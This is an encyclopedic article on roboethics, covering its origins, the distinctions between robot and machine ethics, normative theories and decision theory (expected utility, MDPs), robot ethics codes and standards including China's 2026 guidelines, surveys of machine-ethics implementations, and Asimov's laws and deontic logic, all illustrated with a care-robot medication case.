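# Roboethics and its relation to normative ethics and decision theory

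## What roboethics is and the basic ideas it uses

Roboethics is the applied ethics of the people who design, make, regulate and use robots. It covers practical questions, such as whether a company may sell a companion robot built to fake affection for its owner, or who is responsible for the injury when a machine hands out the wrong medicine. Writers on roboethics draw on normative ethics, the part of philosophy that develops general accounts of right and wrong action, and on decision theory, the formal study of choice when the results are uncertain. The link with decision theory comes partly from engineering. Many robots already plan their movements with its mathematics, and someone has to choose the numbers that represent how good or bad each result would be.

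A robot here means a physical machine that typically takes in information through sensors and exerts force through moving parts such as a gripper or a wheel. By that standard, self-driving cars and pilotless planes are robots, as the philosopher Vincent Müller points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and very few robots have a human shape. Some robots don't use artificial intelligence. For example, a typical factory arm repeats a fixed script and senses almost nothing.

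### How the field began

In 1942 Isaac Asimov published "Runaround", a short story whose robots follow three laws, in order of priority: do not harm humans, obey them, and preserve yourself. The engineers who founded roboethics some sixty years later asked mainly how the builders of robots should act, whereas Asimov's laws govern the robots themselves.

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) recalled that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". He wanted roboticists to start before any such event. In January 2004, his school, a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, where philosophers, lawyers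 and sociologists debated with roboticists for two days. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist who attended, distinguished three attitudes. Some roboticists regarded their work as strictly technical and denied that it carried any moral responsibility. Others wanted robots to respect the social conventions of the day. A third group worried about long-term effects, such as whether robotics would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

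The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) then paid for a longer meeting, the Roboethics Atelier, held in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The meeting produced a catalogue of ethical problems arranged by type of robot (humanoids, factory machines, household servants, surgical and military robots, toys), with contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), as the catalogue is titled, addresses the human ethics of robots' designers, manufacturers and users and sets aside "the robot and its artificial ethics".

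The group made that choice because it was looking only a decade ahead and thought it premature to discuss consciousness or free will in robots. Military robots, terrorism and implants seemed more urgent. Veruggio also argued that unless roboethics first takes root in society, the premises for building any ethics into a robot's control system will be missing. These reasons concern timing and priority, not whether a robot's own ethics is possible or interesting, and the decade the group had in view ended in 2016.

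The boundary also depends on what one takes a robot to be. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) records four very different views. The first is that robots are only machines, which makes roboethics a branch of engineering ethics. The second is that technology has an ethical dimension of its own, since making it is part of what sets humans apart from animals. The third is that a robot can be a moral agent without having a mind, and the fourth is that robots will become a new species, morally better than their makers. Veruggio himself firmly held that roboethics is about the ethics of humans. In Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview published a few years later, he made this earlier decision about scope part of the definition, denying that roboethics is the "Ethics of Robots" or any "ethical chip" in the hardware.

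### The meanings of "robot ethics" and the place of machine ethics

The neighbouring phrase "robot ethics" has at least three meanings, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

"Robot ethics" can mean three things. The first is the ethics of the people involved, which is what Veruggio means by roboethics. This is a broad applied ethics, comparable to bioethics, concerned with human dignity, the rights of the weakest, and who gains and who loses from the technology. The second is the moral code that programmers put into a robot. Any robot with some independence follows rules that somebody wrote, and people can judge by those rules whether it did what it ought to have done. When it fails, the cause may be a faulty motor, a bug, or a situation nobody foresaw. The robot is unaware of the code. The third is an ethics that a robot would hold for itself. Such a robot would understand its choices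 from a first-person point of view, make them freely, and bear responsibility for them in place of its makers.

Suppose a robot lawnmower injures a hedgehog. One question, about the people involved, is whether the maker should have fitted a better sensor. Another, about the code, is whether the mower had a rule to stop for animals and whether the rule worked. Blaming the mower would make sense only if it had an ethics of its own, and nobody thinks it does.

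Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose own decisions take ethical considerations into account. It covers the ethical code programmed into a machine, and would also cover an ethics the machine held as its own, if such a thing existed. "Robot ethics" is then the name for the whole field, roboethics and machine ethics together as they apply to robots. Not all authors follow this usage. Veruggio and Operto reserve "Robot-Ethics" for technical safety procedures, while the American philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, treats "robot ethics" and "machine ethics" as two names for one subject.

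Müller draws the same boundary by treating machines as *objects* of ethics, things that people make and use, or as *subjects*, things that have an ethics to follow. He is doubtful about the second category. A weak notion of machine ethics, he argues, risks saying that a machine "has an ethics" when nobody would normally accept that description, because the machine does not reflect on anything. A strong notion, which requires real moral agents, may at present apply to nothing. The objection is strong against anyone who claims that a machine is morally responsible. It is much weaker against an engineer who only wants a robot to take a person's refusal into account when it chooses, and much of the work in machine ethics requires no more than that.

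Moor's own classification helps here because it has several steps between a mere tool and a person. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes:

- **Ethical impact agents**, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- **Implicit ethical agents**, which have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must give out the right amount of money.
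- **Explicit ethical agents**, which identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's example comes from fiction: Asimov's robots, which consult their laws before they act.
- **Full ethical agents**, which also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

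Moor recommended that research focus on explicit agents because he considered them sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. He thought researchers could leave open the dispute over whether any robot could be a full agent.

Implicit and explicit agents are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. A pill dispenser with a timed lock is an implicit agent because its designers did the ethical thinking and the lock carries out the result. A robot that compares the risk of a missed dose with the unpleasantness of nagging, and then chooses, seems explicit. Müller's example of an explicit agent is similar, a machine that uses formal methods to estimate utility. But designers also chose the figures which that machine compares, and it may have no way to check whether they were the right ones. Moor granted that the difference is sometimes only one of degree.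 His categories are still used, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses their value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

### Levels of ethics

Philosophers divide ethics by the generality of the question. Metaethics asks what moral values and moral claims are. Is "robots ought not to deceive people" the kind of sentence that can be true, and if so, what would make it true? Does the word "ought" commit a speaker to applying the same standard to everyone? Normative ethics develops theories of which actions are right and wrong, and why; a normative theorist wants to know what is wrong with deception in general. Applied ethics brings such theories to a particular practice, so that the question becomes whether this manufacturer may sell this robot, with these phrases in its speech module, to people with dementia. Roboethics belongs to applied ethics. (The Roadmap also lists descriptive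 ethics, which records the standards that a group in fact holds. A survey of what nurses think of care robots is descriptive, and by itself it does not settle whether the nurses are right.)

Roboethics relies mostly on three families of normative theory. We can distinguish them using the example of a companion robot that greets a lonely care home resident with the words "I missed you". The greeting is false if Veruggio is right that a robot displaying an emotion is only using emotional language and feels nothing.

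Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends only on the value of its outcomes. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, the value that counts is well-being. A consequentialist therefore judges the greeting by its effects on the people who hear it. They may feel less alone, but their families may also visit less often because the robot seems to keep them company. The falsity of the greeting matters only if it leads to effects like these. Engineers often like this approach because it turns a moral question into one of prediction and measurement. Critics object that it rules out no type of act in advance.

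Deontology is the view that duties or rights require some actions and forbid others, even when breaking them would have better outcomes. Immanuel Kant, its most famous representative, judged an action by its nature and the will behind it, not by what it achieved. A deontologist may object to the greeting because the maker is deceiving someone who never agreed to it, and the comfort it gives her does not justify the deception. Deontologists disagree about how strict duties are. Some hold that a few duties have no exceptions, while others let a weightier duty override a lesser one, which raises the problem of how to weigh them. Contractualism, which the Roadmap lists separately, holds that moral rules are those rational agents would agree on in an imagined contract.

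Virtue ethics, which goes back to classical Greek philosophy, starts from good character and what a person who has it would do. A virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and kind designer would have the robot say, and perhaps how years of flattery from a machine affect the listener. The answer comes from practised judgment about the case rather than a formula, which makes virtue ethics the hardest of the three to turn into software.

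### Decision theory

Decision theory starts from a simpler situation. An agent has several *acts* to choose from. The world may be in one of several *states*, and the agent does not know which. Each combination of an act and a state produces an *outcome*. The agent has a *probability* for each state and a *utility* for each outcome, a number that expresses how good or bad the outcome is. Utility here need not mean well-being, as it does in utilitarianism; it can stand for whatever the agent, or the agent's designer, cares about. The expected utility of an act *a* is

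EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states *s*, P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome. In words: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can use the lift or the ramp. The ramp always takes 5 minutes. The lift takes 2 minutes if it is working and 12 if it gets stuck, which has a probability of 0.2. If each minute lowers utility by one unit, the lift has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−12) = −4 and the ramp has −5, so the robot takes the lift. If the cargo is blood for an operation, and a delay of 12 minutes counts as −100 because the patient may die, the lift's expected utility is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−100) = −21.6. The ramp's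 is still −5, so the robot takes the ramp.

The building was the same in both calculations. The choice changed only because the judgment of how bad a delay is changed, and decision theory did not supply that judgment. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, then utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These conditions require only consistency, so a burglar's preferences can meet them as well as a nurse's. Decision theory is a method for pursuing given values under uncertainty. The values have to come from somewhere else, and normative ethics is the obvious place to look.

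Utilities matter only for how large the gap between two outcomes is compared with the gap between two others. A figure of −100 has no significance alone, because multiplying every utility by ten, or adding fifty to each, leaves every ranking of acts the same.

A robot usually has to make a series of choices, which engineers model as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has five parts, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state s′. R(s, a) is the reward, the immediate value of taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The process is called Markov, after the Russian mathematician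 Andrey Markov, because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. So if it matters that the robot has already reminded someone twice, the present state has to include those two reminders.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Trying out every policy would take far too long, and the American mathematician Richard Bellman found the way round this in the 1950s. If V(s) is the value of being in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on, then

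V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

with the sum running over all the next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action available there plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The unknown V appears on both sides, which looks circular. With a finite set of states and γ below 1, however, one can begin with any guess for the values, apply the right-hand side over and over, and watch the guesses settle on the true ones. The best policy then picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum.

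Suppose the delivery robot's battery is low. It can recharge now, for a reward of 0, or make one more delivery first, for a reward of 5 and a 0.3 chance of running out of power in a corridor. Let being charged have a value of 40, being stranded a value of 0, and γ be 0.9. Recharging is worth 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36. Delivering first is worth 5 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0) = 30.2. The robot therefore recharges, even though delivering first has a higher immediate reward. An MDP extends the one-off calculation by including the value of the situations that an action leads to.

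In a standard MDP, the agent knows which state it is in. A care robot often does not. It may be unable to tell, for example, whether a resident is confused or merely annoyed. Engineers handle this with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent works with probabilities over states. In both models, the designer sets the rewards or chooses the data they come from, and the agent will pursue them exactly as written.

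### The medication case

In a hypothetical case, a care robot brings a resident her scheduled dose of medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, remind her again, or notify a nurse. Missing the dose could seriously harm her, and the robot's choice affects how likely that is. Reminding her again or notifying a nurse also intrudes on her.

| Act | Chance of serious harm | Value of serious harm | Value of the intrusion |
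|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.05 | −100 | 0 |
| Remind her again | 0.02 | −100 | −1 |
| Notify a nurse | 0.005 | −100 | −4 |

If no serious harm occurs, that part of the outcome counts as 0. The intrusion counts against the outcome whether or not harm follows. Only comparisons between utilities are meaningful, so these figures mean that serious harm is as bad as a hundred extra reminders or twenty-five calls to the nurse. A reader who finds these ratios absurdly high or low disagrees with the values rather than the arithmetic.

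The table also simplifies the robot's options, since in practice it could remind her now and call the nurse in an hour. A fuller model would be an MDP whose states include the hour, the number of reminders and her latest answer. The table also omits why she refuses, whether she understands the risk, and what she has agreed with the staff. A consequentialist will want those facts to correct the probabilities and costs. A deontologist may hold that her refusal limits what the robot may do, and so should not be counted as a cost at all. Moor made the related point that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, and that person could still be right to want to choose it herself.

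## How ethical theory enters codes, standards and robot design

The company that makes the care robot in the medication case has to decide in advance what the robot will do when a resident refuses a dose. Its designers could derive the answer from a single normative theory. They could weigh several modest principles that people with different theories accept. Or they could compare principles with particular cases and revise each in light of the other. Many companies instead follow a code or technical standard, whose drafters have done part of the moral thinking for them.

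### Deduction, balancing and reflective equilibrium

Deduction means starting from a theory, adding the facts and drawing a conclusion. A utilitarian who uses the figures in the medication table would calculate an expected utility of −5 for accepting the refusal, −2 − 1 = −3 for reminding the resident again, and −0.5 − 4 = −4.5 for notifying a nurse. Reminding her has the highest expected utility, so the utilitarian would conclude that the robot should do that. A deontologist might start instead from a duty never to pressure a competent adult into treatment, and conclude that the robot should accept her refusal whatever the expected utilities are.

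Both arguments are valid, but most of the moral judgments are in their premises. The utilitarian has to decide how bad a second reminder is. If it counted as −3 instead of −1, reminding would total −5, and the robot should call the nurse. The deontologist has to decide whether the resident is competent this evening and whether a polite second reminder counts as pressure. An argument from one theory also convinces only people who hold that theory, which is a problem for a company whose customers, nurses and regulators won't all be utilitarians.

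The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered a way round this in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. They proposed four principles for medicine:

- respect for autonomy: let people make their own informed decisions;
- nonmaleficence: do not cause harm;
- beneficence: act for people's good;
- justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

These are mid-level principles, more general than "ask before you touch a patient" and less general than utilitarianism. A Kantian and a utilitarian can each accept them for their own reasons. Each principle holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. Philosophers call this approach *principlism*. Its users first *specify* a principle, narrowing it until it applies to the case, and then *balance* it against the others. Beauchamp and Childress allow balancing to override a principle only if the infringement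 has a realistic prospect of achieving something, there is no better alternative, and the principle is infringed as little as possible.

In the medication case, autonomy favours accepting the resident's refusal, while beneficence favours getting her to take the medicine. Nonmaleficence counts against frightening or nagging her, and justice matters a little because other residents need the nurse too. These principles must then be specified for the case. Respect for autonomy protects informed decisions, so the robot or the staff should find out whether she knows what the medicine is for. If she does, and just doesn't want any more pills tonight, the case for accepting her decision is strong. If she believes she has already taken it, a short explanation serves both autonomy and beneficence. The requirement to infringe the principles as little as possible favours that explanation over calling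 the nurse, and rules out hiding the pill in her pudding.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes advisory software from 2006 that applied Beauchamp and Childress's principles using rules it derived from training cases. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. The patient may not foresee the consequences, so the software treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, gives autonomy less weight and advises the nurse to try again to persuade the patient. The nurse can ignore the advice, and the developers never tested the system with real users in a clinic.

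The advice is sensible if the patient really has misunderstood. But a dangerous choice doesn't prove confusion, and a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment. The result therefore depends on somebody's assessment of what the patient understands, and the four principles provide neither that assessment nor their own relative weights. In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert complained that principlism gives people a checklist of considerations but no unified theory for resolving conflicts between them.

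John Rawls, the American political philosopher, named the remaining method *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts with considered judgments, which are verdicts on cases that people hold confidently when calm, and draft principles that might explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, people revise whichever is less credible, and they continue until the principles and judgments fit together.

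Suppose the staff of the care home start with the principle that the robot should always defer to a competent refusal. Then they imagine a resident who refuses her blood thinner three days in a row while the robot tells nobody, and they are sure this would be wrong. They revise the principle so that the robot may report a refusal but not override it. Next they imagine it reporting every skipped vitamin tablet, which seems to them like spying, so they limit reports to doses that matter. They may also revise a judgment about a case to fit their principles. A nurse who at first saw nothing wrong with hiding pills in food may change her mind when she sees that no principle she is willing to defend would allow it.

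One objection is that people's starting judgments may be prejudices, which the method would only make more consistent. Two careful groups might also reach different conclusions. Defenders reply that every method has to start from some moral beliefs, and they recommend a wide version, which also tests the principles against background theories and facts about the world. For a robot maker, using the method means that the rules in the software are provisional and that each incident in a real home is a reason to review them.

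### What codes and standards borrow

An ethical theory can shape a code or law's wording, the reasons for adopting it, or the way people apply it. In *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) use this division to sort scholarship on the European Union's AI Act. They find deontology in the law's content, which bans certain practices whatever their benefits. Consequentialism entered through the law's design, since the European Commission compared the expected costs and benefits of policy options before it proposed the Act. Virtue ethics enters, if at all, through the judges and officials who apply the rules.

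Albayrakoglu and Aydin also tried to measure how closely the Act matches the three theories. They used eight language models that turn sentences into vectors to compare the Act with encyclopedia descriptions of each theory. In all eight models, deontology was the closest to both the preamble and the legal provisions. They claim only an association, and it seems right to read it as a weak one, because laws consist largely of obligations and prohibitions. Their vocabulary would resemble that of deontology even if legislators had chosen every clause by cost-benefit analysis.

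The same caution helps with codes for robots, beginning with the precautionary principle in Veruggio's Roadmap of 2006. The principle comes from environmental policy. Under the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle is meant for situations in which nobody has reliable probabilities for an expected-utility calculation. In 2006, for example, no one knew how years of conversation with a machine would affect people with dementia. A maker applying the principle might begin with a small trial and watch for signs that users were withdrawing from family and friends.

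Precaution works as a duty on the maker to act before harm is proven, although a prediction of harm triggers that duty. Its weakness is that it can support both keeping the robot out of the home and using it. Without the robot, residents get no reminders at night, which may also cause serious harm that no one has measured, so somebody still has to decide which danger to guard against.

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, published five Principles of Robotics in 2011, after an expert workshop in 2010. The principles have no legal force. The fourth is that designers should not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Comfort to the user does not cancel this duty, so a company could not defend an exploitative deception by showing that users were happier.

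The scope of the duty is less clear. The companion robot's "I missed you" is false, but it may not exploit anyone. In their commentary, the drafters accepted that a robot may give an impression of feeling and that this can be a comfort. They worried about a maker who waits until the owner is attached and then announces that the robot "needs" something expensive. On that reading, the greeting is permissible as long as the owner can find out what the robot really is and the company does not profit unfairly from her attachment.

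The British Standards Institution first published BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and issued the current edition in 2023. The guide takes its method from safety engineering. An engineer who assesses a factory arm lists the hazards, such as a crushed hand, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and then reduces the risk. BS 8611 extends this procedure to *ethical hazards*, which are potential sources of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on the robot.

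This risk calculation is consequentialist in form. The developer treats the greeting as a hazard, estimates it, and reduces it to an acceptable level, perhaps by having the robot occasionally mention that it is a machine. The calculation resembles the one in the medication table, but the data are poorer. Losses of dignity are much harder to count than crushed hands in a factory, so the developer's estimates of severity and frequency depend heavily on judgment, and a company with a product to sell has a reason to estimate low.

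IEEE 7000, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued in 2021, is a design process. A team that follows it explores where and how people will use the system, asks those affected what they value, ranks the values, turns them into requirements that engineers can test, and records its decisions. The second step explicitly uses normative theory. The team asks what benefits and harms the system could bring (utilitarianism), how it might affect its users' character (virtue ethics), and which duties it involves (deontology). It can also add questions from local traditions.

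For the care robot, a talk with residents might produce the value "being the one who decides". The engineers could turn this into a requirement that the robot explain a dose once and then accept a refusal, unless a nurse has marked the medicine as critical. A tester can check this requirement, which makes it an improvement on "respect autonomy". But IEEE 7000 does not settle which values should take priority. A team could follow every step carefully and still rank the values badly, and a second team could follow the same steps and design a different robot. Care-centred design, which starts from the relationship between a carer and the person cared for, settles more of the moral question in the method itself. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving go further and contain outright prohibitions.

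### China's guidelines and its plan for a mandatory standard

On 30 November 2026 China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Robots must be conspicuously labelled as robots and must not imitate human identity in ways that could mislead people, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). People must be able to suspend, adjust or stop a robot's operation. The guidelines are stricter than the EPSRC's demand for transparency, because their ban on hiding a robot's nature applies even if no one exploits the confusion.

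Other parts of the guidelines rely on risk assessment. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a robot's degree of autonomy should help determine its risk grade and how closely people supervise it, and developers must repeat the assessment after a major technical update or a change of use. Developers of robots for children, elderly people or people with disabilities must do a separate assessment and add protective features.

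The guidelines come from the artificial intelligence subcommittee of China's national committee on the ethics of science and technology. They are not a mandatory product standard, as the Balkan broadcaster N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) notes. The same subcommittee also wrote guidelines on brain–computer interfaces, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered to researchers "for reference" in *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024). The robot guidelines probably have a similar standing, even though they often use the word "must".

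Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. It asked the public to comment by 9 December on whether to start writing the standard, and N1 gives the drafting period as 18 months. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) refers to "draft standards", although drafting had not begun, but correctly adds that they are not in force. The project is one of nine in a package that also covers electrical and mechanical safety. According to the Xinhua report *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意* (周, 2026), the ministry had already published a draft plan in August for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with ethical limits and the assessment of social effects among its subjects.

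If the standard follows the proposal, a humanoid will have to identify itself as a robot while it is switched on. Users will have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand, and will be able to turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. Makers will have to limit "excessive" companionship and may not encourage emotional dependence, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The drafters, who will have to define "excessive", include the manufacturers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, N1 reports. In June, UBTECH presented lifelike companions whose premium versions cost around $137,000. These firms know the machines better than almost anyone else, but they also have a financial interest in how much companionship the standard allows.

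The most interesting provision for decision theory is in the November guidelines, which, Global Times reports, forbid developers from making longer usage or stronger emotional attachment an optimisation objective. Most rules for robots limit what a machine may do, but this one limits what may enter its *objective function*, the quantity that the machine or its training process is designed to maximise. In a Markov decision process, the ban therefore applies to the reward R(s, a).

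Suppose a companion robot can spend the evening chatting with a resident or help her telephone her daughter. The chat gives her comfort worth 5 and keeps the robot in use for 40 minutes, while the call gives her comfort worth 6 and takes 5 minutes. A designer who wants to sell subscriptions adds 0.05 to the reward for each minute of use. The chat now scores 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 7 and the call 6 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.25, so the robot chats. If the designer removes the usage term, the scores are 5 and 6 and the robot places the call, without needing a rule against keeping her from her family.

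A designer can restore the old behaviour without including time or attachment in the reward, though. Suppose the robot earns 0.1 for every smile its camera detects, and the chat brings 20 smiles and the call 4. The chat scores 5 + 2 = 7 again, and the call scores 6 + 0.4 = 6.4. Smiles are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that tends to rise with the forbidden one. The optimising may also happen outside the robot. A company could install two versions of its software in a hundred homes each and keep whichever people use for longer. Neither version's reward includes usage, but the company has still selected for it. Since the guidelines cover research and development as a whole, it would be reasonable to apply the ban to that kind of selection too.

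Compliance is easy to check only when somebody has written the reward down as a formula. Many systems learn their reward from users' ratings, and people may rate a robot highly because they have become attached to it. An auditor would then find nothing in the code that mentions attachment. The neighbouring requirements are therefore important, because they concern a robot's effects, whatever its objective was. They require developers of companion robots to assess the risk of attachment and dependence, and to give users a way to end the relationship.

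The ban has the form of a duty, because a maker may not aim at attachment even to relieve loneliness. Attachment that arises as a side effect is a matter for assessment and safeguards. Deontologists often draw a similar line between harm a person intends and harm they only foresee. But a consequentialist could support the same ban by arguing that companies paid by the hour will misjudge how much attachment is good for their customers. We can't tell from the wording alone which reason the drafters had in mind.

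### What researchers have built into machines

Codes and standards govern the people who make robots. For machine ethics, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) is the standard count of which ethical theories researchers have used. Its team searched eight databases, found about 700 results, and kept papers that described a system with explicit ethical variables in enough detail to build it. They then followed up related work, which brought the total to 49 papers. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted these by ethical theory, discussed their disagreements, and marked a paper "ambiguous" if they could not reach a consensus. The team then sent the results to the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, 12 suggested changes, most of them minor.

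| Theory in the machine | Entries | How it chooses or judges |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 | Checks actions against rules or duties |
| Consequentialist | 9 | Compares the value of predicted outcomes |
| Particularist | 2 | Judges each case by its own features and by precedent |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 | – |
| Hybrid | 12 | Combines at least two approaches |
| Configurable | 4 | Leaves the theory to whoever installs it |
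| Ambiguous | 8 | Fits none of the categories clearly |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper presents two systems, one that maximises utility and one that weighs prima facie duties. *Particularism* is the view that no general principle fits every case, so a feature that counts against one act may not count against another. Six of the 12 hybrids put duties first and turn to consequences second, for instance when rules conflict. One does the reverse, and five have no fixed order. Only one hybrid includes virtue ethics, which it combines with particularism.

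Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the pattern to what is easy to program. Engineers can

write a general rule into software more easily than they can prepare it for unforeseen cases. Virtue ethics concerns character, and it's hard to say what honesty or kindness requires of a machine that can only choose among a few actions. The techniques used are consistent with this explanation, since logical reasoning was the most common and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning. Deontology's lead in the table is therefore evidence that rules are convenient to program, but it gives no reason to think that deontology is true, or even that the builders believed it.

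The labels describe the structure of the software, which limits what one can conclude from them. A rule utilitarian, who wants everyone to follow the rules that would produce the most well-being overall, could give a robot the same rules as a Kantian would, and the two robots would behave alike. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the systems would still differ in where the rules get their authority, but for a machine this is a fact about its designers. The counts are also out of date, since the newest papers in the survey are from 2018, before robots began to take instructions from large language models.

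More than half of the surveyed papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios with results that looked reasonable to the authors. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. A proof can show that a system meets its specification, which is valuable if the specification is right. The tests compared a system's answers with the opinions of ordinary people, the opinions of experts, or the law. Each of these standards has limits, since ordinary people once widely accepted slavery, experts disagree about fundamentals, and the law does not cover most everyday lies. Only about a quarter of the papers involved a robot, real or simulated.

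Nallur found that many researchers instead use a moral dilemma as the test, and a machine passes if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. This seems a poor substitute. Dilemmas are rare, and they are famous because people disagree about them, so passing shows mainly that the machine agrees with its author. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that people agree well enough on decent behaviour in many areas of ordinary life, so evaluation is less of a problem in practice than it looks in theory.

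Tolmeijer and colleagues call for sets of typical cases from a single domain, with answers that experts in that domain accept, and Nallur also suggests domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step. For the care robot, such a set could contain a few hundred refusals of medicine from real homes. Each case would include the medicine, the resident's condition and her reasons for refusing, along with a response that nurses, pharmacists and residents have agreed on. Without agreeing on a theory of ethics, they might well agree that a robot should call someone when a resident with diabetes refuses her insulin for the second time.

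## Duties and rules as a robot's code

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that duties and rules were the most common kind of ethics in the machines they surveyed. The best-known rules for robots are Asimov's three laws, which put avoiding harm to humans first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.

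A programmer could turn this ranking into a series of filters. The robot lists its possible actions and strikes out any that break the First Law. It then strikes out those that disobey an order, unless that would leave none, and uses its own safety to choose among the rest. No amount of obedience can make up for an injury, whereas in the medication table a large enough benefit outweighs any drawback. In "Runaround", the laws act more like opposing forces. A valuable robot with an extra-strong Third Law receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Under a strict ranking it would go straight in, but instead it circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance.

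The filters work only if the robot can tell what counts as harm. In Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people flattering falsehoods because it counts hurt feelings as harm. A care robot's designers would have to decide whether nagging is harm, and how likely a harm must be before the law applies. In the medication case, all three acts leave some chance of serious harm, from 0.005 to 0.05. The First Law eliminates every act the robot has if any chance counts, and doesn't apply to the missed dose if only certainty counts. A threshold in between would work, but Asimov's wording doesn't include one. Today's robots that follow rules written in ordinary language have the same difficulty.

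A single law can conflict with itself even when its terms are precisely defined. Suppose a care-home resident refuses a drug she badly needs, and the robot could force it on her. It must either injure her or let her come to harm, and ranking the laws doesn't help because Asimov's First Law contains both prohibitions. A designer could split the law and put the ban on injury first, but then the robot could not give chest compressions, which often break ribs, to someone whose heart has stopped. Even the duty to rescue can conflict with itself, as when two residents fall at the same moment in different rooms. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a robot collapses when a psychologist convinces it that answering a question and staying silent will both hurt the people in front of it.

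### Deontic logic and the refused dose

A designer who writes the rules in a formal language can at least look for such conflicts before installing them. Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in its modern form in 1951, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p ought to be the case. An act p is *forbidden* if O(¬p), where ¬ means "not", and *permitted* if it is not forbidden. In the standard version, O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, that is, in every possible situation where nobody neglects an obligation. As long as there is at least one ideal world, two principles follow:

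- if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q);
- O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this logic fails on an ordinary kind of instruction. Let *d* mean that the resident takes her dose and *n* that the robot calls a nurse. Her care plan contains three rules, and the evening adds a fact:

1. O(d): she ought to take the dose.
2. O(d → ¬n): it ought to be that if she takes it, the robot does not call a nurse.
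3. ¬d → O(n): if she does not take it, the robot ought to call a nurse.
4. ¬d: she does not take it.

People follow instructions like these every day. In this logic, however, lines 1 and 2 give O(¬n) by the first principle, and lines 3 and 4 give O(n). The robot both ought and ought not to call a nurse, which the second principle rules out. Because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a program that derived its duties this way could also prove that it ought to hide the pill in the resident's pudding.

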